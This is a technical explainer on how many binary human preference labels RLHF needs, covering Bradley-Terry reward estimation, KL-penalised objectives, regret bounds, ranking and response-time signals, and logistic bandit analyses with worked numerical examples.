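# Sample efficiency of learning from binary human preference feedback

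## What is a preference label, and what does learning efficiently from it mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgements of their answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, and picks the better response. This choice, called a preference label, is one bit of data that records which response won, but not by how much or why. Developers collect labels in this form because annotators find it easier to compare answers than to give them absolute scores (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*). Comparisons still take time and money to collect, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists the expense of large, high-quality preference datasets among RLHF's practical limits. This is why there is interest in sample efficiency,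 which is how good a model a developer can get from a given number of labels.

### One prompt through the training loop

Much of the later theory starts from the procedure that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model built on GPT-3. Before collecting any preference labels, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. The fine-tuned model is the reference policy, where "policy" means the rule that gives each possible response to a prompt its probability. One of their example prompts reads "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". With made-up responses and scores, it goes through the loop like this:

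1. The developer draws the prompt from a large collection. For InstructGPT, most prompts came from users of OpenAI's interface.
2. The model writes two responses. Response A lists five concrete things to try. Response B lists three and then offers general encouragement.
3. An annotator reads both and picks A. The label is 1; had B won, it would be 0.
4. The developer updates the reward model, a second network that turns a prompt and a response into one number. Suppose it currently scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.1, which amounts to a predicted 57% chance that A wins. A did win, so the update pushes A's score up and B's down, with a force proportional to the missing 43%.
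5. The developer updates the policy. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. This step uses no new human labels.

The developer can then go back to step 2 with the updated model, or stop.

InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt instead of judging one pair at a time, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Across 33,000 prompts, that makes between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, but they are not independent labels. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons within a ranking were so correlated that a reward model overfitted after a single pass through the shuffled set. A strict ranking of nine responses holds at most 18.5 bits, while 36 independent binary labels could hold 36. The theory counts independent judgements on single pairs,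 so counting every comparison from a ranking overstates the number of labels.

### From reward gap to win probability

Learning from wins and losses requires some assumption about what produces them. Nearly all the theory uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward, and that the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference between the two rewards:

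P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

That difference is the reward gap.

| Reward gap | Odds on the better response | Probability that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

The model therefore has noise built in. At a gap of 1, it predicts that annotators pick the worse response more than a quarter of the time. R_max, the largest possible gap between two responses, matters a good deal in the proofs.

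InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people who share one reward function and judge independently would agree that often if every pair had a gap of about 1.6. The disagreement could therefore come entirely from the randomness in the Bradley-Terry model, but it could just as well arise because annotators want different things. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

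Labels reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to the career prompt would not change any win probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a shift does not change the best policy either.

Most proofs also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and response. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) suggests computing the features with a pretrained language model whose last layer has been removed. Learning the reward then means estimating the d weights from the labels.

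### Offline and online learning

In offline learning, the reference policy generates all the response pairs, annotators label them once, and the developer trains on the resulting fixed dataset. In online learning, the current model generates the pairs in batches, and the developer updates the model on each labeled batch before it generates the next.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) implements both online and offline learning, with 64 prompts to a batch and one choice per prompt. It also tests a compromise called periodic learning, in which the developer gathers 400 batches (25,600 labels), retrains the initial model on everything collected so far, and uses the new policy to generate responses for the next 400 batches. InstructGPT was close to offline learning, since most of its comparisons involved responses from the supervised model.

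The usual argument for online learning is that it improves coverage, meaning how well the labelled responses represent those that a good policy would produce. An offline dataset for the career prompt might contain only bland lists. If training moves the model towards detailed, personal advice, the reward model has to score text unlike anything an annotator compared. In online learning, annotators compare responses that the model currently writes. But coverage may not fully explain the advantage of online learning. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports a clear advantage for online methods that follow-up experiments could not convincingly attribute to the coverage or the quality of the offline data alone.

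Theorists study the online case as a contextual dueling bandit. In each round the learner sees a context (the prompt), picks two actions (the responses) and observes only which one wins. In a bandit problem, the learner's choice does not affect which prompt comes next.

### What the learner tries to maximise

A policy that chases the reward model's score without restraint will end up exploiting its mistakes. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's probability. The KL-penalised objective is

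J(policy) = average reward − (1/eta) × KL(policy, reference policy)

A large eta means a weak penalty. Many papers write beta for 1/eta.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues give as a known result. For each prompt,

best probability of a response = reference probability × exp(eta × reward) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put this formula back into the objective. For any policy, J falls short of its maximum by exactly (1/eta) × KL(policy, best policy), averaged over prompts. That quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies coincide.

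If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy under a KL penalty picks the better one 52.5% of the time at eta = 0.1, 73.1% at eta = 1 and 99.3% at eta = 5. The best policy thus stays random, and every response that the reference policy might give keeps a nonzero probability. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the formula to express the reward gap in terms of the policy's probabilities. Z then cancels, so the developer can fit the policy to the labels without a separate reward model.

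### Regret, sample complexity and the step between them

Regret is the total reward the best policy would have earned over T rounds, minus what the learner earned. Sample complexity is the number of labels that is enough to find a policy within a stated error, epsilon, of the best. Li and colleagues use both kinds of measure. They judge training by how far the final policy falls short of the best, and deployment by regret, because users read the responses during deployment while the model is still learning.

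Papers define regret differently, and a small regret under one definition need not be small under another. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, define dueling regret using the average shortfall of the two policies the learner runs, since a user who sees two options should get two good ones. Wu and colleagues measure the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective, whereas Li and colleagues measure it in plain reward.

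An upper bound on regret, such as d × sqrt(T) after T rounds, can be converted into a label count with a few lines of algebra.

- Dividing by T gives an average shortfall per round of at most d/sqrt(T).
- The learner has used T policies along the way. Pick one of them at random, and its expected shortfall equals that average.
- Setting d/sqrt(T) equal to epsilon gives T = d²/epsilon².

With 10 features and an error of 0.1, this comes to 10,000 labels. Halving the error or doubling the number of features quadruples the count. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general rule that regret of f × T^(1−a) becomes a sample complexity of order (f/epsilon)^(1/a), with a = 1/2 in the square-root case. If regret grew only with the logarithm of T, roughly 1/epsilon labels would be enough.

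An expected shortfall of 0.1 still allows a larger one in an unlucky run, and a guarantee that holds with a stated probability needs more labels. *Experiment Planning with Function Approximation* (2024) gives such a guarantee for contextual bandits, provided the contexts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It adds 8B × sqrt(ln(1/delta)/T) to the average regret, where B bounds the size of the rewards, and it holds with probability 1 − 3 × delta. For B = 1 and delta = 0.05, the extra term at 10,000 labels is 0.14, which already exceeds the total error of 0.1 allowed in the simple calculation. Reducing the total error, including this term, to 0.1 takes about 57,000 labels, for a guarantee with 85% confidence. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from the whole run. It does not cover the last policy, though developers normally want to ship either that one or the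 one that tests best.

### Why a bound is not a forecast

Theorists usually state these results in big-O notation. Regret of O(d × sqrt(T)) means regret of at most some constant times d × sqrt(T), and the constant can be 2 or 2,000. Õ notation also omits logarithmic factors. The label count implied by such a bound grows with the square of the constant, so a constant of 10 instead of 1 raises the count from 10,000 to a million.

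A one-line summary of a theorem can omit other large factors. Chen and colleagues present an online RLHF algorithm whose regret grows as sqrt(T), under what they call mild assumptions. The full bound includes a factor of exp(2 × r_max + eta × r_max), where r_max caps the size of the reward's weights. For r_max = 1 and eta = 10, this factor is about 163,000 before squaring. Kappa, the inverse of the logistic curve's smallest slope, similarly inflates other bounds.

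Many regret bounds are also uninformative at small T. If regret is at most 1 per round, it is at most T after T rounds. A bound of d × sqrt(T) improves on that only once T exceeds d², which for 1,000 features means a million labels. For some algorithms the threshold is even higher. Chen and colleagues discuss a standard method for multi-step problems whose square-root rate applies only after about S³AH³ episodes, for S states, A actions and H steps. With ten of each, that is ten million episodes.

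Finally, an upper bound has to hold for the hardest problem that satisfies its assumptions. Real prompts and annotators may be much easier to learn from, in which case far fewer labels are enough, or they may violate the assumptions, in which case the bound does not apply. The bound d²/epsilon² shows how the worst-case number of labels scales with d and epsilon, but it is not an estimate that a developer can use to set a labelling budget.

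### Three assumptions behind the guarantees

The standard guarantees assume that one reward function underlies all the labels. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with 60% probability. Each preference implies a reward gap of 0.41, but the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, so no reward function fits. The general preference model drops this assumption. It assigns a win probability to every pair of responses to a prompt and requires only that the probabilities of the two possible outcomes add up to 1. It permits cyclic preferences, and the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which a reward function generates all the probabilities.

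A single reward can also fail because people's preferences differ. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on labels from four out of five groups of annotators. The models predicted those annotators' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the fifth group's with 69.6%. The drop is small, but all five groups came from one team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI had screened, so this result is weak evidence about the general public.

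The guarantees also assume that annotators make errors only as the Bradley-Terry model describes, which means rarely when the gap is wide. Under the model, the worse response wins 0.7% of the time at a gap of 5. If inattention reverses 5% of all labels, a flip rate (rho) of 0.05, the worse response wins 5.6% of the time, eight times as often, and a learner based on the model will greatly underestimate the gap.

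The remaining assumption is that preferences stay fixed. The proofs treat every label as evidence about the same weights, and their averages shrink with T only because old labels remain accurate evidence about those weights. Kausik and colleagues doubt that human feedback is so stable even within one sitting, because a reader's assessment can swing between opposing sentiments during a single text. Tastes and circumstances have more time to change over the months a model is deployed, so labels from the first month may describe preferences that people no longer hold.

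## How many labels does it take to estimate a reward from a fixed set of comparisons?

Under the standard assumptions, the simplest estimation problem is a single pair of responses that many annotators judge independently.

### One pair of responses

If annotators choose response A 55% of the time, the reward gap is 0.2. To confirm that annotators prefer A, a developer might use a test with the conventional 5% chance of finding a preference when the responses are equally good and 80% chance of detecting a preference when the true split is 55/45.

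Over n labels, A's observed share varies around its true value with a standard deviation of sqrt(p(1−p)/n). That is 0.5/sqrt(n) for an even split and 0.497/sqrt(n) for a 55/45 split. The test reports a preference if the observed share lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. To clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true share has to sit a further 0.84 standard deviations beyond it. The distance from 50% to 55% must cover both:

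0.05 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497) / sqrt(n)

This gives an n of about 780. For a 75/25 split, which is a reward gap of 1.1, the distance is 0.25 and n falls to about 29. Close comparisons take many labels to settle, though picking the wrong response in a 55/45 case lowers the reward by only 0.2.

### Why a large gap is easy to detect and hard to measure

Fisher information is the standard measure of how much information a label provides about the size of the reward gap between two responses, as opposed to which response is better. If each label carries Fisher information I about the gap, a good estimate of the gap from n labels has a standard error of about 1/sqrt(n × I).

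The derivation of I for a preference label uses the gap g, the label y, and the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)) that A wins.

- The log-likelihood of one label is y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p).
- Since the slope of p with respect to g is p(1−p), the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to g simplifies to y − p.
- Fisher information is the variance of that derivative, which is p(1−p).

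A label's information about the gap therefore equals the slope of the logistic curve at that gap.

| Reward gap | Probability that the better response wins | Information per label | Labels to tell which is better | Labels to measure the gap with standard error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | – | 16 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 12 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 6 | about 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 6 | about 88,000 |

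The fourth column uses the same 5% and 80% criteria with exact binomial probabilities. The minimum is six labels, because five labels would all agree by chance 6% of the time.

The last two columns move in opposite directions because a large gap can be estimated only from upsets, the labels where the worse response wins. At a gap of 10, an upset occurs about once in 22,000 labels. Until one occurs, the data fit a gap of 10 about as well as a gap of 15, and the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap goes to infinity. A standard error of 0.5 requires about four upsets, whether the gap is 5 or 10.

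A developer who only has to choose between these two responses can ignore the problem, but it matters when the reward model has to weigh one feature against another. Suppose raters nearly always prefer the more accurate of two equally long responses, and the shorter of two equally accurate ones. To compare a more accurate response with a shorter one, the model needs estimates of both reward gaps.

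### From one gap to d weights

With a linear reward, each label is evidence about a combination of d weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. When the data cover every direction in feature space, the bound takes this form: with probability at least 1 − delta,

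error ≤ C × kappa × sqrt((d + log(1/delta)) / n)

Here n is the number of labels and C is a universal constant whose value the paper does not give. The error is the distance between the estimated and true weights, in a norm that depends on the dataset. In plain terms, it is the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward gaps over the labelled pairs.

Kappa equals 2 + exp(R_max) + exp(−R_max), the inverse of the information in a label when the two responses' rewards differ by R_max. The printed lemma has R_max/2 in the exponents, but its proof uses R_max. The proof is right, because responses at opposite ends of the reward range differ in reward by R_max.

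The table below gives the number of labels needed for a root-mean-square error of 0.5 with d = 10. The third column uses Zhu and colleagues' bound with C = 1 and 95% confidence. The fourth uses the large-sample formula for maximum likelihood, d × kappa / error², in the worst case, where every labelled pair has the largest gap.

| R_max | Kappa | Labels according to the bound | Labels according to the large-sample formula |
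|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 4,700 | 380 |
| 5 | 150 | 1.2 million | 6,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 25 billion | 880,000 |

Most of the difference comes from an extra factor of kappa in the bound. The proof assumes both the smallest possible slope and a noise level high enough to cover any label. These two extremes can't occur together, because the variance of a label's noise is p(1−p), which is also the slope, so labels are nearly noiseless where the curve is flat. The large-sample formula accounts for this, but it is an approximation that requires large n, whereas the bound holds at every n.

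Even the better formula grows exponentially with the reward range. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, reach the same conclusion for pairs drawn at random. In their simulations with 5 and 10 features, the error of the choice-only estimate rises steeply as the true weights grow. If all ten-feature comparisons were near-ties instead, 160 labels would be enough. A developer with a fixed dataset can't choose the comparisons, but learners that choose what to compare can avoid much of the exponential factor.

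Real reward models are neural networks, for which the theory is weaker. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that does not shrink as labels are added. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remove that term, so the error shrinks as 1/sqrt(n), but they require the labelled pairs to carry information about every direction in parameter space. That takes at least as many pairs as there are trained parameters, and no human dataset is large enough for a reward model with billions of parameters.

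### A small average error and a bad policy

These bounds average the error over the labelled pairs, but the policy depends on the reward of the highest-scoring response. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with one prompt and four responses where the average error is small but the estimated reward of the highest-scoring response is inaccurate. The reward's three weights have true values −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

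| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward after one upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every label in the dataset compares response 1 with response 2, except one that compares response 2 with response 3. Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so a large dataset measures the second weight precisely, but the estimate of the first weight depends on the one other label. Response 2 has a true reward 1 lower than response 3, but under the Bradley-Terry model it still wins 27% of the time. When it does, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the first weight is the highest value permitted, and a policy that maximises the estimated reward picks response 1, whose true reward is 1 lower than that of response 4.

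With 10,000 labels, the root-mean-square error over the labelled pairs would be about 0.03, because the one badly estimated pair barely affects the average. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 would not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall stays above 0.1 for any number of labels.

Their remedy is to estimate rewards pessimistically:

1. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood.
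2. Collect all the weight vectors that lie within the error bound of the fitted ones.
3. For each policy, compute its average reward under the least favourable of these vectors.
4. Choose the policy for which this worst case is best.

In the example, some plausible weights give response 1 a very low reward, so the pessimistic learner avoids it. Response 4 depends only on the well-measured second weight, so its worst-case reward approaches its true reward as labels accumulate. In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 labels, repeated 100 times at each size, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrank towards zero while the ordinary policy's did not.

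The guarantee for the pessimistic policy multiplies the estimation error by a coverage coefficient, which measures how far the best policy's responses extend in directions that the dataset barely samples. If a single feature distinguishes the best policy from a reference response, and a share s of the labelled pairs differ by one unit in that feature, the coefficient is 1/sqrt(s). The number of labels needed grows with the square of the coefficient, so a dataset in which 1% of pairs differ this way needs 100 times as many labels as one in which all of them do. The coverage requirement is fairly modest, because the data have to cover only the best policy. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall of smaller order than (coverage coefficient) × sqrt(d/n) on every problem, so the pessimistic estimate scales as well as possible in n, d and coverage. The problems used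 in their proof keep rewards in a narrow range, so this lower bound does not show that the exponential factor is necessary.

When no features link the responses, coverage depends on whether chains of comparisons connect them. If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, no number of labels will rank A against C. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) judges a reward model by how often it orders two responses correctly, and cites a result that the number of labels needed for this depends on the size of the reward gaps and how well the comparisons connect the responses.

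Developers can't run the pessimistic procedure exactly on a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalizing the policy for moving away from the original policy, as InstructGPT does, serves a similar purpose by keeping it near responses that the data cover. They do not prove that the penalty achieves the same guarantee.

### Ranking several responses at once

Zhu and colleagues analyse rankings of K responses, like those InstructGPT's annotators gave, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry beyond pairs. In this model, the annotator picks a response as the best with probability proportional to exp(reward), then picks the next best from those that remain in the same way, until all are ranked.

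They analyse two ways of learning from rankings of K responses. The first maximises the likelihood of whole rankings. The second splits each ranking into pairs and treats them as separate labels, as InstructGPT's developers did. Both estimates converge to the true weights, and with enough data the first is more precise. The finite-sample error bound for whole rankings has an extra factor of K², but they attribute that to a loose analysis. In their simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, the whole-ranking method had the smaller error, and the gap was wider for K = 9 than for K = 4.

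When K responses are equally good, a Plackett-Luce ranking of them carries as much information as 2 × (K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) independent labels.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Independent labels it is worth | Worth after splitting into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting thus wastes about an eighth of the information in a ranking of nine. Counting all 36 pairs as independent labels is a much bigger error, since it overstates the size of the dataset threefold. Whether ranking saves money depends on how long it takes and how carefully people order the middle of a long list. Zhu and colleagues consider only short lists for this reason, and cite advice to rank no more than seven options.

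### Scores and strength of preference

A numerical score can convey the size of the reward gap, which a comparison discards. If an annotator could state the gap directly, with random error of standard deviation 2, one statement would provide as much information as one preference label at a gap of 0 and about 38 labels at a gap of 5. However, comparisons have the advantage of not needing a common scale. One annotator's 7 may be another's 5, so a learner has to correct for this difference before pooling their scores.

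Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons are the wrong data to use. They prove that no algorithm can always select the best model from a record of which response is better on each prompt. If one model is better on a medical question and another is better on a matter of style, a developer who cares mostly about medicine and one who cares mostly about style would produce identical labels but want different models.

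The proof assumes noiseless labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators sometimes choose the response with the lower reward, and how often they do so reveals the size of the reward gap, though slowly. Whitfill and Slocum have two replies. The first is that datasets usually contain each pair only once, so nobody observes how often annotators would choose the lower-reward response in that pair. This isn't decisive, because a reward model with shared features pools evidence across pairs, and Zhu and colleagues' bound doesn't require any pair to recur. The second reply is harder to answer. Annotators would almost unanimously reject both a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the win rates would be the same even though the stakes differ. More labels can't correct this, because the error comes from treating consistency of choice as a measure of importance.

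To measure importance directly, they asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The annotators reported that this took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The results vary with how realistic the test was:

- With simulated, noise-free reward gaps, a model trained on the size of the gaps did better after 2,000 training steps than a model trained on plain labels did after 14,000.
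- With real judgements and a choice between two models that differed on three prompts, the payment data led to the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for plain labels.
- With real judgements and full training, the two models gave the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that scores models by their win rate against GPT-4, the payment data raised the rate from 3.8% to 5.9%.

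The dramatic saving in the simulation therefore says little about what hypothetical payments from real annotators would save.

Graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" or "much better", are a cheaper option. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits a reward model with learned thresholds between the grades, and predicts the grade of unseen comparisons to within one level about 85% of the time. This shows that the grades contain a learnable signal, but not how many labels they replace.

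### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, and an interface can record the time without extra work from the labeler. The theory uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one response over the other drifts at a speed equal to the reward gap, with random fluctuations, until it reaches an upper or a lower threshold. The threshold it reaches determines the choice. With thresholds at 1/2 and −1/2, the choice probabilities exactly match the Bradley-Terry model, and the average decision time is tanh(gap/2) / (2 × gap).

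When the reward gap between two responses grows from 5 to 10, the probability that the better one wins rises only from 99.3% to 99.995%, but the average decision time halves. Sawarni and colleagues use this relationship between gap and decision time to build an estimator whose variance grows only in proportion to the gap. For a single pair with a gap of 5, their formula gives a standard error of 0.5 after about 41 timed labels, compared with 600 untimed ones. At a gap of 10, the same precision takes 80 timed labels or 88,000 untimed ones, while at a gap of 0, timing doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

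*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same diffusion model to show that response times let a learner adapt to new kinds of annotator when binary labels alone do not suffice. How well both results apply depends on whether annotators of long texts behave as the model assumes. Sawarni and colleagues do not test this, since they simulated all the response times in their experiments, including those for a real dataset of image pairs.

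*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used real response times. Its method needs no exact formula linking time to preference. It assumes only that an annotator's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences than the same annotator's slower choices, and it trains the reward model to reproduce that order. On synthetic data, the method matched a standard Bradley-Terry model with 61–83% as many labels. On MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models, response times were useless as a signal of preference strength. The workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have obscured the time they spent deciding, so a simpler interface might give a better result.

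Kaufmann and colleagues tried two other signals on the same data. Using annotators' reports of whether their preference was slight or clear improved the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair improved the score by 3.0 points, and matched the standard model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. However, this measure of agreement relies on the dataset having four labels for every pair. The experiment does not compare it with using the same number of labels on four times as many pairs, so it may not reduce the total number of labels needed.

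## What do regret bounds for logistic bandits establish?

A learner that chooses which responses to show can gather labels where they are most useful, but then people have to read its bad guesses along with its good ones. The logistic bandit is the simplest model of this trade-off. Suppose an assistant shows a user one response at a time and receives a thumbs-up (1) or a thumbs-down (0). Each round has three steps:

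1. The learner sees a menu of actions, each described by a vector x of d features.
2. It picks one action.
3. It observes a 1 with probability mu(x·theta) and a 0 otherwise, where mu(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The vector theta holds d unknown weights, and x·theta is the log-odds of a thumbs-up. The standard proofs assume that x has length at most 1 and theta has length at most S, so all log-odds lie between −S and S. They also assume that the learner knows S and that theta never changes, so they don't cover preferences that drift. A preference between two responses fits the same formula if x is the difference between their features, although the learner then picks two responses at once, which changes the problem in other ways.

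Regret here is measured in success probability, so it counts lost thumbs-ups, whereas rewards in the Bradley-Terry model are measured in log-odds. A drop in log-odds from 5 to 4 reduces reward by one unit but lowers the chance of a thumbs-up by only 1.1 percentage points.

### Kappa and its variants

Kappa is now the inverse of the logistic curve's smallest slope over all the log-odds that the problem allows. It is 22 if they run from −3 to 3 and, as with reward gaps, 150 from −5 to 5 and 22,000 from −10 to 10. Large values are common in practice. Faury, Abeille and colleagues give the example of online advertising in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020). If one viewer in a thousand clicks, kappa is about 1,000.

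A single number for the whole problem turns out to be too crude. Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2021), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, use three:

- kappa covers every action and every theta that the learner considers possible.
- kappa_X covers every action, but only under the true theta.
- kappa* covers only the best action under the true theta.

Suppose the learner knows only that theta has length at most 10, while the actions' true log-odds run from −5 to −1. Then kappa is about 22,000, kappa_X is about 150 and kappa* is about 5. If the true log-odds ran from −5 to 5 instead, kappa* would equal kappa_X, because the logistic curve is as flat at the best action's log-odds of 5 as it is at −5.

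### How an optimistic learner works

Most algorithms in this literature are optimistic, meaning they act as if each action were as good as the evidence allows. Abeille and colleagues' version, OFULog, repeats four steps.

1. It fits theta to all the outcomes so far by maximum likelihood, with a small penalty on large weights.
2. It builds a confidence set around the fit, wide enough to contain the true theta in every round with a stated probability, such as 95%.
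3. For each action, it finds the highest success probability that any theta in the set would give it. It plays the action for which this figure is highest.
4. It records the outcome and starts again.

Suppose the confidence set puts action A's success probability between 0.55 and 0.65, and action B's between 0.30 and 0.85. The learner plays B. If B is better, the learner has found a good action. If it isn't, further outcomes lower the upper end of B's interval until it falls below A's.

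Either way, the loss in that round is at most the width of B's interval. The top of the interval is at least the best action's true probability, because otherwise the learner would have played another action, and B's true probability is at least the bottom of the interval. Total regret is therefore at most the sum of the interval widths for the actions played.

With a single weight to learn, the width shrinks like 1/sqrt(t), and summing it over T rounds gives about 2 × sqrt(T). With d weights, the learner has d directions to explore, which multiplies the sum by sqrt(d). The confidence set must also hold for all d weights together, which widens it by another sqrt(d). Together these give the d × sqrt(T) in nearly every bound of this kind.

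### Why the local slope matters

Filippi and colleagues proved the first regret bound for logistic bandits in 2010, which multiplies d × sqrt(T) by kappa. Faury and colleagues trace the factor of kappa to a proof that combines worst cases from different parts of the curve. The same kind of mismatch inflates Zhu and colleagues' bound for fixed datasets.

For an action with log-odds of 5 that the learner has played 100 times, the older analysis bounds the error in the estimated probability by 1.9, which is useless because that error can't exceed 1. The analysis uses the noise of a fair coin (a standard deviation of 0.5) and the information per outcome on the flattest part of the curve (1/150), so the estimated log-odds could be wrong by 0.5 × 150/sqrt(100) = 7.5. It multiplies this by the steepest slope on the curve, 1/4, to get the error in probability.

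If we now use the action's own slope, 1/150, throughout, the error in the log-odds is about sqrt(150/100) = 1.2, and the error in the probability is about 1.2/150 = 0.008. The estimate of the log-odds is still imprecise, but this hardly matters, because the success probability is almost the same across the range of uncertainty.

The learner doesn't know the slope of the logistic curve, because it depends on the unknown theta. But the curve is self-concordant, meaning that its slope never changes at a rate greater than the slope itself. Shifting the log-odds by 1 therefore changes the slope by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Between log-odds of 4 and 5, for instance, the slope drops from 0.018 to 0.0066. So a learner whose estimate of theta is roughly right also has roughly the right slope.

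Faury and colleagues use this to build a confidence set that weights each past outcome by the slope at the action that produced it. The noise variance equals that slope, so in flat regions the low noise cancels the low information, and the radius of the set no longer depends on kappa. The standard concentration inequality for linear bandits applies one cap on the noise to every outcome, so they had to prove a new one that uses each outcome's own variance.

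The bound still depends on kappa because it includes a correction for errors in the slope, and this correction is proportional to kappa times the square of the interval's width. The squared widths shrink like 1/t, so they add up to order log(T), while the widths themselves add up to order sqrt(T).

### From kappa × d × sqrt(T) to d × sqrt(T/kappa*)

Without constants and logarithms, the main bounds developed like this:

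- Filippi and colleagues (2010): kappa × d × sqrt(T).
- Faury and colleagues (2020): d × sqrt(T) + kappa × d². A simpler algorithm of theirs achieves sqrt(kappa) × d × sqrt(T), which Filippi and colleagues had conjectured was possible.
- Abeille and colleagues (2021): d × sqrt(T/kappa*), plus a term that is at most kappa_X × d² and often far smaller.

A larger kappa* makes the 2021 bound smaller. The proof shows that the leading part of the regret is at most of order d × sqrt(sum of the slopes at the actions played). Replacing each slope with its maximum of 1/4 gives Faury and colleagues' bound. But a good learner eventually plays actions close to the best one, whose slope is 1/kappa*, so the sum is about T/kappa*. When the best action succeeds 99.3% of the time, actions close to it succeed almost as often, so playing them adds very little regret.

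Abeille and colleagues call this the permanent regime. It follows a transitory regime, in which the learner still plays what they call detrimental arms. If the best action has positive log-odds, these are the actions with log-odds of −1 or less. If the best action has negative log-odds, they are the actions where the slope is at most half its value at the best action. Detrimental arms far down the curve almost always return a 0, so playing them adds a lot of regret and provides little information. A run of zeros is enough to show that one action is bad, but it leaves theta uncertain, so another bad action may look promising until the learner tries it too.

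The regret from the transitory regime is at most of order d² plus the number of times the learner plays a detrimental arm. How large that number gets depends on the menu:

- With at most K detrimental arms, the transitory regret is of order d² + d × K. For d = 10 and K = 20, that makes 300.
- If the actions fill the whole unit ball, each bad action has a good one directly opposite, and the learner finds the good side quickly. Abeille and colleagues give d³ for this case in one result and d² in another.
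- In the worst case, the regret is of order kappa_X × d². Dong, Ma and Van Roy had shown in 2019 that some logistic bandits are this hard: if kappa can grow with T, there are problems on which no algorithm's regret grows noticeably more slowly than T.

Extra information can also shorten the transitory regime. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) adds a second kind of feedback to the 0/1 rewards. If that feedback meets a certain condition, the second term of the regret bound falls from order kappa × d² to order d².

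### A worked example

The table assumes 10 features and 100,000 rounds, and sets every constant and logarithm to 1. Kappa, kappa_X and kappa* are all 150 when log-odds range from −5 to 5, and all 22,000 when they range from −10 to 10. Regret can't exceed 100,000, so any larger entry guarantees nothing.

| Bound | Range of 5 | Range of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Filippi and colleagues | 480,000 | 70 million |
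| Faury and colleagues | 18,000 | 2.2 million |
| Abeille and colleagues, worst menu | 15,300 | 2.2 million |
| Abeille and colleagues, transitory term of d² | 360 | 120 |

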